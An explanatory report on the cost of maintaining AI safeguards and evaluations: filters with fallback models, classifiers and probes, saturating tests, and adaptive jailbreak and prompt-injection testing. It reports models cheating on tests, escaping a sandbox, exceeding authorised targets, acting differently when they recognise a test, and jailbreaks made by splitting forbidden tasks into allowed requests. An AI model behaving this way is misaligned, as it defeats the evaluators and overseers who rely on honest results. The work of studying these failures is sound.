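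A company that sells models of different strengths can reuse an older, looser safeguard design for the weaker ones. Sonnet 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

### The older model behind the filter

When the filter on Fable 5 blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the app tells the user which one. This is more helpful than a refusal and makes a broad filter easier to tolerate. For businesses that connect their own software to the model, a blocked request fails with a stated reason unless they write their own fallback or opt in to Anthropic's. Some of the upkeep therefore passes to customers, who have to maintain their fallback code.

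At launch, the rule was to use the latest Opus model, which was then Opus 4.8. Opus 5 came out in July, and by August it was answering the blocked biology requests. But Fable 5.1's blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces.

The most likely reason is that Opus 5 is too good at hacking. In a test with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%. Anthropic ran these tests on the models without their filters, so the figures overstate what the public could get from Opus 5. Even so, a fallback model is a better safeguard if it lacks the dangerous ability.

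Anthropic therefore has to keep Opus 4.8 running for as long as Fable 5.1 depends on it. The expense is small while many customers still choose to use Opus 4.8. Once they have switched to other models, Anthropic would be running Opus 4.8 mainly to support the filter on Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 also needs its own safeguards, which have to withstand new attacks and comply with new laws.

Replacing Opus 4.8 as the fallback would also create work. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the filter triggered consistently in its tests and Opus 4.8 took over. With a stronger fallback, that conclusion would no longer follow, and Anthropic would have to assess the whole combination again. The problem could get harder if every newer model is also better at hacking. The developer would then have to keep an increasingly outdated fallback, train a model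 that is deliberately weak in the dangerous subject, or go back to plain refusals.

### Filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google

Meta's Llama Guard is a family of text classifiers that anyone can download and place around any language model. Each version is a Llama model fine-tuned to classify a conversation as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, to identify the category of harm.

| Version | Released | Built from | Categories | Main change |
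|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 6 | First version |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 11 | Categories based on an industry standard |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 14 | Eight languages, and misuse of code tools |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, cut down to 12 billion | 14 | Text and images in one model |

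A text classifier doesn't have to be replaced along with the model it guards. A business that uses Llama Guard 3, for example, can change the model behind it and keep the filter, as long as the filter still passes its tests. Meta released new versions of Llama Guard mostly to cover more categories, more languages and then images. But it also moved the classifier to a newer Llama model each time, so it had to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests.

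OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, removes another part of the work. Most classifiers learn one policy during training, so a change of policy means new examples and a new training run. This model instead receives the policy as text along with each item it has to check. It reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict. A forum for video games could write a rule against discussing cheats in the morning and enforce it in the afternoon. Somebody still has to test the new wording, but nobody has to retrain anything. (The first Llama Guard could also follow a different list of categories in its instructions, though Meta had trained it on a fixed list.)

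A model that reads the policy costs more per check than an ordinary classifier, because it has to reason about the policy each time. If retraining the classifier costs $40,000 and the policy-reading model costs an extra fifth of a cent per check, the extra running cost equals the cost of retraining after 20 million checks. The policy-reading model would therefore save money for a small forum that changes its rules every month, but not for a service with billions of messages.

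When it released the model, OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item takes a lot of time and computing. For its own products, it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check. It also said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. That figure covers more than one filter, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, but it suggests that the extra computing per request is not yet trivial everywhere.

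OpenAI used a similar two-stage arrangement for GPT-5 and its ChatGPT agent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first stage looked for topics such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is simpler to define and probably needs fewer updates when attackers change their methods. But it also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage, which uses more compute.

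Google DeepMind uses probes with Gemini, its main family of models. Kramár and colleagues, who described the work in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones because they missed a few harmful sentences among thousands of harmless ones. Fixing this by training on long inputs is expensive, so they designed new probes, including one that picks out the strongest signals in a text rather than averaging over all of it.

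The probes needed more varied training data, as well as the new design, to be reliable across all the conditions the researchers tested, such as long conversations and jailbreaks. So a probe may need work even if its model's weights stay the same, for example when a developer lets users submit longer documents. A refitted probe can also do well on the old test examples but fail on a new kind of input.

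Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind got the best results for the money by combining probes with a second-stage check by a language model. This was an ordinary model with written instructions, so it needed no special training and would be easy to replace. Kramár and colleagues also had some early success using AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, to search for better probe designs. If this works reliably, a developer could automate the refitting and part of the redesign, and people would mostly need to check the new probe.

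## Evaluation suites that wear out

Every safeguard covered so far needs retesting on each new model, so the tests need upkeep too. An evaluation suite, the set of tests a developer runs before release, can stop working even if nobody changes it. A stronger model may get nearly everything right, find a way around the task, or notice that it is being tested.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation has up to six parts. The tasks are what the model has to do, and the environment is the software it does them in. The settings include which version of the model the developer tests, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores the results. A human baseline is the score people get, or the time they take, on the same tasks. The threshold is the result that would change a decision, such as whether the model needs more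 safeguards.

One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model could run a deceptive influence campaign on social media. The table shows the test's parts and how a new model can disrupt each one.

| Part | In the influence-campaign test | How a new model can cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Two campaigns, one to lower voter turnout and one to inflame social divisions | It completes nearly all of the work |
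| Environment | Simulated platforms that ban accounts and limit posting | It escapes the simulation or recognises it |
| Settings | Helpful-only model, eight attempts at each of three sizes of campaign | Its options or defaults differ from the old model's |
| Grader | A rubric worth 32 points | It earns points in ways nobody foresaw |
| Human baseline | None reported | It needs longer tasks, which also take people longer |
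| Threshold | Running a whole campaign with under 10% human oversight, among other conditions | Its score no longer settles the decision |

A developer can often replace one part of a test and keep the rest. If the tasks took six person-weeks to write, the environment four and the grader two, and only the grader is replaced, the carry-over is 10 of 12 person-weeks, or 83%. If the developer retires the test and starts again, the carry-over is close to zero.

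### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. Anthropic dropped CyberGym, which measured whether a model could reproduce known software flaws, from the Fable 5.1 card for this reason. The card includes a harder test, ExploitGym, in which the model has to turn a flaw into an attack that runs unauthorised code. ExploitGym contains 869 real flaws, and for each one its builders had to supply the source code, an input that triggers the flaw and a place to run the program.

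Replacing a saturated test of cyberattack skill counts as upkeep, because the new test measures the same skill. Adding a test for a danger that no earlier model posed would be scope growth.

The Firefox test may wear out next, because Mythos 5.1 has a 98% success rate and a better model could score only slightly higher.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored near the ceiling of the influence-campaign test, with medians of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two campaigns. Those scores are within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. Near the ceiling, the test can't distinguish a model that barely reaches the tier from one that is well past it. Claude also played the people being persuaded, while the tier depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs.

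Anthropic had introduced this version of the test only in July, with Opus 5, which scored 23.5 and 26. The company is now building a more realistic successor and strengthening its protections in the meantime. When a test wears out, a developer can therefore have to pay for both a replacement and precautions that a clearer result might have made unnecessary.

Anthropic has also stopped running its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience working with the model, along with trends across many benchmarks. In its August risk report, the company said it was less confident than before in its judgement about automated AI research, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

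Sometimes a developer can get more use out of an old test by scoring it differently. In one biology test, the model analyzes measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better sequences. Anthropic used to report only the best design and the accuracy of the model's predictions over all sequences. It found that the median design and the accuracy on the top 5% of sequences separated recent models better. It added those measures without having to write new tasks or recruit new people, and kept the old measures so it could still compare the models with 57 people who have taken the test since 2018.

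Reaching the maximum score is less of a problem for tests of safeguards. Fable 5.1's filter got the maximum score on Anthropic's test of whether it flags each category of harmful cyber request. The test can no longer detect improvement, but it would still show if the filter got worse.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test can also become useless while models still score well below its maximum. Anthropic plans to drop a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which the model designs DNA fragments that could get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order and assemble into a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for only one of ten viruses, so the test is far from saturated.

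According to Anthropic, the grader may reject some approaches that could work and pass some designs that would not produce a functioning virus. A higher score therefore might not mean a more dangerous model. The most direct way to check would be to make the designs in a laboratory, which would be dangerous and expensive. Until somebody finds a safe substitute for that check, retiring the test saves work but leaves a gap in the evaluation suite.

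The virology test has a different weakness. Expert virologists averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Anthropic already treats models this strong as able to help with known biological weapons, so another score far above the experts' average mostly confirms that decision. The test could still help Anthropic assess a much weaker model.

### Broken settings, environments and graders

Many evaluation failures have nothing to do with the difficulty of the tasks. After updating the virology test for new reasoning settings, Anthropic compared scores from the old and new versions to check that they still roughly matched. Re-validating the test in this way added to the work of testing the model.

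Gray Swan, an outside firm that tests models, mislabelled some runs of Claude 5 models as "without thinking", meaning that the model didn't reason before answering. Anthropic had changed the default in its API so that the newest models reasoned unless the tester explicitly turned reasoning off. Nothing crashed, and the wrong labels appeared in earlier system cards.

The corrected results suggest how much such a mistake can matter. In one test, an attacker hides instructions in what a model sees while operating a computer. The attacks succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Opus 5 with reasoning and 3.57% without it. Anyone who took 0.18% to be the rate without reasoning would have underestimated the weakness about twentyfold.

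A test can even measure the wrong model. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking filters on, and a blocked request may go to an older model. In one of Gray Swan's coding tests, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. The result shows what a customer would get, but it reveals little about Fable 5.1 itself. A developer that wants to measure both has to run the test with the filters on and again with them off.

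Test environments also break. Anthropic has an internal test in which an automated attacker tries to get cyber help from a model behind its safeguards. Before testing Fable 5.1, staff improved the sandbox, the sealed-off computer where each task runs. Two tasks broke, so staff removed them and added seven new ones. They also switched to a newer model for detecting attempts that are scored as successes without really achieving the goal, and settled on eight runs per model. These changes made the old scores no longer comparable, so Anthropic reran the test on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 in addition to testing the new model.

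Stronger models also need stronger sandboxes. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. The partner searched its records, found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed, and fixed the hole. Opus 5 was tested after the repair, so nobody knows whether it would have used the hole too.

The best figure for how badly old environments can age comes from the computer-use exercises Anthropic trains its models on, which, like tests, each consist of a task, an environment and a grader. During Mythos 5.1's training, staff found that some exercises rewarded guessing passwords, then audited the whole collection. About half of the exercises either encouraged cheating or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic had checked them with older models that were too weak to find some of the loopholes, and had not rechecked the older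 exercises after improving its checks. It has since found that weaker models can catch more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and better instructions, so part of the remedy is spending more on computing.

Using models as graders creates another problem. ExploitGym uses the model under test to judge whether an attack used the intended flaw, so part of any change in score between models could come from the change of judge. A fixed judge would avoid this but may eventually be too weak to understand what newer models are doing.

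### What ran again without changes

Other tests needed no repair. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same 112 harmful computer tasks it had used for Opus 5. The new model refused 85.71% of them, the same share as Mythos 5. Anthropic also repeated its child-safety protocol and kept the same settings for a test of whether a model can deliberately misbehave only 1% of the time.

Most of these are tests of conduct, which tend to last longer than tests of ability. Ability tests tend to wear out because developers are trying to make their models more able, but a more capable model won't necessarily refuse more harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 refused fewer of the 112 tasks than Opus 5, although it is the stronger model overall. A developer has reason to repeat a conduct test as long as models can still fail it.

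### Why harder tests take more work to build

Some of the most demanding tests measure whether a model can complete a long job by itself. METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, since models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

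Someone therefore has to measure how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the model, and takes the geometric mean of their times when they succeed. In January, METR (2026) published a list of the method's limitations by one of its main developers, who called building the tasks and timing people on them "both super expensive".

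Suppose METR pays three people $100 an hour to attempt each task. An eight-hour task costs 3 × 8 × $100, or $2,400. A 64-hour task costs $19,200 and takes each person eight working days. If METR needs completion times from three successful attempts, and half the people fail after working the full 64 hours, it has to pay six people, and the cost rises to $38,400.

The time horizon has to double three times to go from eight hours to 64. On METR's long-run trend, it doubles every six or seven months, so the increase would take 18 to 21 months. But horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months before the January post, and at that rate it would take less than a year. If the tests have to keep up, the cost of timing people on one task could grow eightfold in one or two years.

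It is also harder to get people to finish long tasks. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR has put little weight on its data about how reliably people complete tasks, because participants had weak incentives to complete long ones. The post argues that even this imperfect data gives a fairer comparison than holding models to a fixed success rate. Better data would probably require higher pay or bonuses for finishing.

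METR can save money by estimating a task's length instead of timing people doing it, and it has only estimates for most of its longer tasks. In a March analysis of its own results, METR (2026) found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. Averaging three people's times would narrow the factor for human times to about 1.8. The estimates matter most for the strongest models, whose scores depend on the longest tasks. METR roughly calculates that correcting for the noise could lower these models' time horizons by about 30%, though the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

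### How METR's suite ran out

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time a person needs to do it, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. To estimate h well, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including many that the model usually fails.

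METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", although it was already an expanded version of the original. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was too strong for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut the estimate to just over seven hours. METR also tried counting all the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This lowered the estimate from 12 hours to nine, even though the model's record had improved, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for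 a few odd failures on easy tasks. With more long tasks, choices like these would affect the estimate less.

Cheating makes the measurement less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if they were left out. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

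METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It assessed Mythos 5.1 in a similar way, relying primarily on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. This approach takes much less work than building a new suite of week-long tasks, but it makes an outside evaluator more dependent on the company whose model it is evaluating.

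### The cost of running the tests

The card for Fable 5.1 gives time and token budgets for several tests, which allows a rough estimate of the computing they require. In one biology test, the model predicts which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. The test has five versions, each attempted eight times, so testing one model takes 40 runs. Each run may use up to 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor and two million tokens.

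That adds up to at most 960 processor-hours and 80 million tokens. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, the hardware would cost up to $2,880. If every token were billed at Fable 5.1's output price of $50 per million, the tokens would cost up to $4,000. The total of $6,880 is about a third of the cost of timing three people on a single 64-hour task in the earlier example.

The human times, though, are paid for once, when the test is built, and can be reused in full for as long as the tasks stay in use. The computing has to be paid for again with every model, so by the third model its total would exceed the $19,200 for the human times. The human times also cost less per model the longer a task stays in use. They cost $400 per model for an eight-hour task used for six models, and $6,400 per model, 16 times as much, for a 64-hour task used for only three.

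Evaluating each new model also takes staff time. An evaluation takes METR at least one or two weeks. The runs, six per task and about 1,000 in total, should in theory take about a day, but the software breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to review suspicious runs. METR doesn't have the capacity to test every release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

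### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behavior loses much of its value if the model knows it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it believes the situation is real. To look for signs of this during training, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 read transcripts and flag any in which the model mentions a grader that the prompt did not. Mythos 5.1 mentioned such a grader in most of its long coding exercises when it began reinforcement learning. The rate stayed fairly constant during training and was similar to that of Opus 5 on matched tasks. In exercises about alignment and harmlessness, the rate was around 5% at the end of training.

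During training, the model is right that a grader is scoring it. The worry is that it will learn to look for graders everywhere, including in safety tests. The 5% figure is more troubling than its size suggests because those exercises are the closest to the tests Anthropic uses to judge the model's character.

Counting how often a model writes that it may be in a test also misses cases where it treats a conversation as a test without writing so. Anthropic examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that describes a model's internal activations in plain language. In one simulated conversation, a user became heavily dependent on the model over many months, and the model responded well, encouraging the user to talk to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise.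 The model didn't consider in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a roleplay until much later, and then only briefly.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. With the same tool, Anthropic found cases in which the model apparently thought its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. So a developer can't correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

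METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR took some comfort from the model's open cheating, because a company that catches obvious misbehaviour might also catch something more serious. It says it could become more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, evaluators may need to investigate more when a score improves.

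In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, never did. The improvement may well be real, as OpenAI had strong reasons to fix the behaviour. But the score alone can't rule out that Astra recognised the situation, and because the rate is already zero, the test can't measure further progress. To learn more, OpenAI would need harder or less recognisable cases.

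Making a test harder for a model to recognise takes work. Anthropic uses other AI models to carry out its broad audit of behaviour. It connects the model being tested to real sandboxed computers, and some sessions include copies of the company's own code. Some sessions also start from real work that employees did with Claude. Anthropic uses this work sparingly, partly because a transcript written by one model looks unnatural to the next, so some of the most realistic material is also the hardest to reuse.

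Ability tests also need to be realistic, because developers can train models on almost any task with an automatic grader, as METR's January post points out. A model may then do better on such tasks than on messier real work. To avoid overestimating it, an outside evaluator has to build tasks more realistic than the developer's own training material. METR suspected this problem with Mythos 5.1, which did extremely well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought it plausible that the training of Claude models had targeted similar tasks.

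### Where old and generated tests are enough

A developer can use an old, easy test to rule out a danger, because a model that fails the easy version is unlikely to manage the hard one. Mythos 5.1 scores near the ceiling of the influence-campaign test, but the helpful-only version of Sonnet 5 scored only 18.5 and 22 out of 32. A developer can therefore keep using the same test for its smaller models without building a new one. Anthropic's policy of sometimes skipping uplift trials for models behind the frontier saves work for a similar reason.

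A low score rules out a danger only if the model performed as well as it could. Refusals, bad settings and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) can all make a capable model score low. To check for sandbagging, Anthropic had a grader model review 800 transcripts from its biology and cyber tests of Mythos 5.1, and found no sign that sandbagging had affected the results. This check adds work to re-validation, but far less than creating a new test would.

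Test tasks can also come from problems that people have already solved at work. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model gets a copy of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. The engineers' solution is the answer key. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 still scores below that. New problems keep arising in normal work, so this kind of test should be easier to refresh than one that needs hired experts. But outsiders can't easily build or check it, because it depends on private company records.

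Developers can share costs too. Researchers from several universities, a research institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built ExploitGym, so no single company had to construct all 869 cases. But the tasks in a public test may end up in later models' training data.

The cheapest new tests are AI-generated conversations. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its old multi-turn test of influence operations with 160 conversations, ten from each of 16 scenarios. Policy experts write the scenarios and a Claude model plays the user, as in Anthropic's other tests of long conversations. Generating more conversations would mostly take computing time. The new test also covers subtler requests, such as editing text or sorting posts for a campaign whose dishonest purpose becomes clear only gradually.

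Generated conversations work well for checking what a model will do, because the developer can judge the answers by reading them. They are much less useful for measuring a model's effect on people. To find out whether Mythos 5.1 could win a stranger's trust or change someone's belief for more than a few hours, Anthropic would need to recruit human participants and follow up with them later.

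## Testing against attackers who adapt

People are also hard to replace as attackers in tests of safeguards. Somebody who wants a model's help with a cyberattack watches how the safeguard responds, changes their approach and tries again, rather than working through a fixed list of prompts. What they learn from one model often helps them with the next, so a safeguard can get weaker between releases even if nobody has changed it.

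### Why an unchanged safeguard can weaken

Years of trouble-free use are weaker evidence for a safeguard than for ordinary software, because attackers deliberately try what nobody has tried before. If a payroll program miscalculates the pay of anyone who works on 29 February, it will do so every leap year until somebody fixes it, but the fault won't spread to other dates. A long record without trouble is decent evidence that such a program will keep working, as long as the conditions it runs in stay the same. With a safeguard, one person may need weeks to find a jailbreak, but thousands of others can copy it within minutes of its appearing online.

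Attacks developed against one model can also work on later ones. In a test of browser-using models, Anthropic developed attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on later models. On Fable 5.1, 2.64% of the attempts succeeded without extra safeguards, and none succeeded with the product's strongest safeguards.

To plan for attackers who learn, cryptographers assume that the attacker already knows exactly how the system works, and they rely only on the key staying secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this principle in 1883. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to go through them all. Publishing the design doesn't shorten that search. Mathematicians sometimes find a shortcut, and then everyone has to move to another design, but the designer can still state in advance what an attacker would have to achieve.

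Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI safeguard, because nobody knows how many jailbreaks a model has or how long it should take to find one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that a defence that takes a few days of computing to break is very different from cryptographic security. It argues that if a cluster of graphics processors can beat a defence in 24 hours, the defence only increases the amount of computing an attacker needs.

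### Twelve defences that looked strong

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. In most of the original papers, attacks almost never succeeded. But researchers had typically tested such defences with a fixed set of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program run with little compute.

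The new tests used attackers that adjusted to each defence. The attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the best ones. In some versions the attackers were software, and in another they were more than 500 people in an online competition. For most of the 12 defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as they did for two defences against prompt injection. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human competitors found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

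These defences were mostly research designs, and Nasr and colleagues tested each one by itself, whereas a company can combine several layers and ban accounts that keep attacking. The researchers also gave their attackers generous computing resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail. Their results are a good reason to distrust a reported attack success rate near zero, but they don't show how much effort it takes to break a defence.

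When a new model is re-validated, rerunning old attacks costs little, but checking whether it resists current attackers requires a search for new ones. Nasr and colleagues consider skilled people the most effective searchers, and large-scale testing by people is expensive. Automated searches can be expensive too. One standard method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a 20-token string.

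### How long it takes to break a model

AISI has measured how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart, both with safeguards against biological misuse. On the first model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak. On the second, the experts had to develop a new one, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long.

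That increase means better protection, but it also makes testing more expensive. A weak safeguard fails quickly, so testing it costs little. Suppose that expert testers find jailbreaks at random moments but at a steady average rate. If the average search takes ten minutes, the chance of finding nothing in 30 minutes is about 5% (e⁻³). Finding no jailbreak in 30 minutes therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the average is longer than ten minutes. To show that it is longer than seven hours, the testers need 21 hours without a jailbreak, and to show that it is longer than 70 hours, they need 210. At an assumed $200 an hour, the three tests cost $100, $4,200 and $42,000.

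*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than $300 was enough for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

By the end of October 2026, AISI had not published a second trends report, so the newer figures come from tests of individual models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted attacks on the model's biology and cybersecurity safeguards before its April release. According to The Decoder, AISI still developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

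The pattern continued with GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Those measures may be one reason FAR.AI later found the model so expensive to break, though the two groups also used different methods.

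The seven hours in 2025 was for biology and the six hours in 2026 was for cybersecurity, so the two figures don't show that progress has stopped. Cybersecurity is harder to protect because so much legitimate work resembles an attack. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks* said that requests outside the best-protected subjects took testers about ten minutes. For the latest models of different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Six hours for cyber requests may therefore be an improvement.

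Expert hours may also become a poor measure of what an attacker needs. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With software like this, an attacker might need some computing and very little time to get past a safeguard that would occupy an expert for days. Testers can use it too, which could make finding new attacks less expensive.

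After a jailbreak is found, somebody has to repair the safeguard and test it again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one, so developers may pay testers to find problems that others already know about.

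### What the testing totals leave out

Developers publish some figures on how much testing they bought or organised. Anthropic's papers on its two versions of Constitutional Classifiers report the hours of testing. The figures for Fable 5.1 come from the two outside firms that attacked its cyber safeguards.

| What the testers attacked | Subject | Recorded effort |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers (early prototype) | Chemical and biological weapons | Over 3,000 hours |
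| Second Constitutional Classifiers | Chemical and biological weapons | 1,700 hours |
| Fable 5.1, by Trajectory Labs | Cyberattacks | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests |
| Fable 5.1, by 10a Labs | Cyberattacks | Over 6,700 prompts |

The hours fall about 40-fold, but they come from different kinds of testing, so the drop doesn't show that testing now takes less work. The first two totals come from research on a new kind of filter, and the 74 hours from one contractor's check of one release. An hour from a member of the public competing for a reward also isn't equivalent to an hour from a contracted specialist. The total for 10a Labs counts prompts instead of hours, and it mixes manual prompts with automated ones. A script can send hundreds of prompts in the hour a person might spend on one.

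The totals also leave out much of the work. Anthropic ran an automated attacker, a helpful-only model that can call the protected model up to 400 times and return to an earlier point in the conversation when the filter blocks it. Gray Swan ran another automated attacker on 24 pieces of vulnerable code and 200 questions. That attacker got no working exploits from the code and useful answers to only two questions.

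Even an unsuccessful attack can create work for the developer. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1, but it reported 11 possible breaks, and someone had to review the transcripts. In one case, the model found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each allowed. Only four of those produced a working exploit, and in all four the testers needed a weaker model to supply the critical steps. A reviewer has to understand both the policy and the attack to judge such a case.

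When testers stop without finding a break, they might have needed one more hour to find it or a thousand. By the arithmetic above, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak is evidence that testers of that skill would need more than about 25 hours on average to find one on those tasks. That is useful evidence about Fable 5.1, but we can't use it to predict whether the next model will need more testing or less.

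A better series would track one firm's hours and fees on the same tasks across releases. The data for this may exist, since both firms had used these tasks on Fable 5 and Opus 5. Even then, the hours would partly reflect how much testing Anthropic chose to buy.

### A benchmark that needs new attacks

Gray Swan keeps its tests current by holding competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models as they used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model do something harmful without revealing it in its final answer to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

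The prize money was $40,000, or about $4.60 per successful attack. That is a low price for new test material, though it excludes the cost of the staff who built 41 scenarios and ran the event. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so the participants had evidently not run out of ideas when it ended.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to update the benchmark every quarter, because fixed collections of attacks go out of date as attacks and defences change. The version in the Fable 5.1 card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models. Nine scenarios and 670 attacks, more than a third of all the attacks, were new to Anthropic's reporting since the previous card.

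Renewing the benchmark makes it harder to compare models over time. Competitors tailor their attacks to the models in the competition, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that were not included. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic dropped some older models that recent competitions had targeted. A developer that wants both current attacks and a long record of comparable results would have to keep running the old version of the benchmark alongside the new one.

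On the renewed benchmark, Fable 5.1 did much better than its predecessors. The first column of figures below gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The others give the share of all attempts that succeeded in a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. That test used an older and a newer version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. All three models reasoned before answering, and the last column shows results with Anthropic's probes for detecting prompt injections added.

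| Model | Benchmark, 15 attempts | Older Shade | Newer Shade | Newer Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

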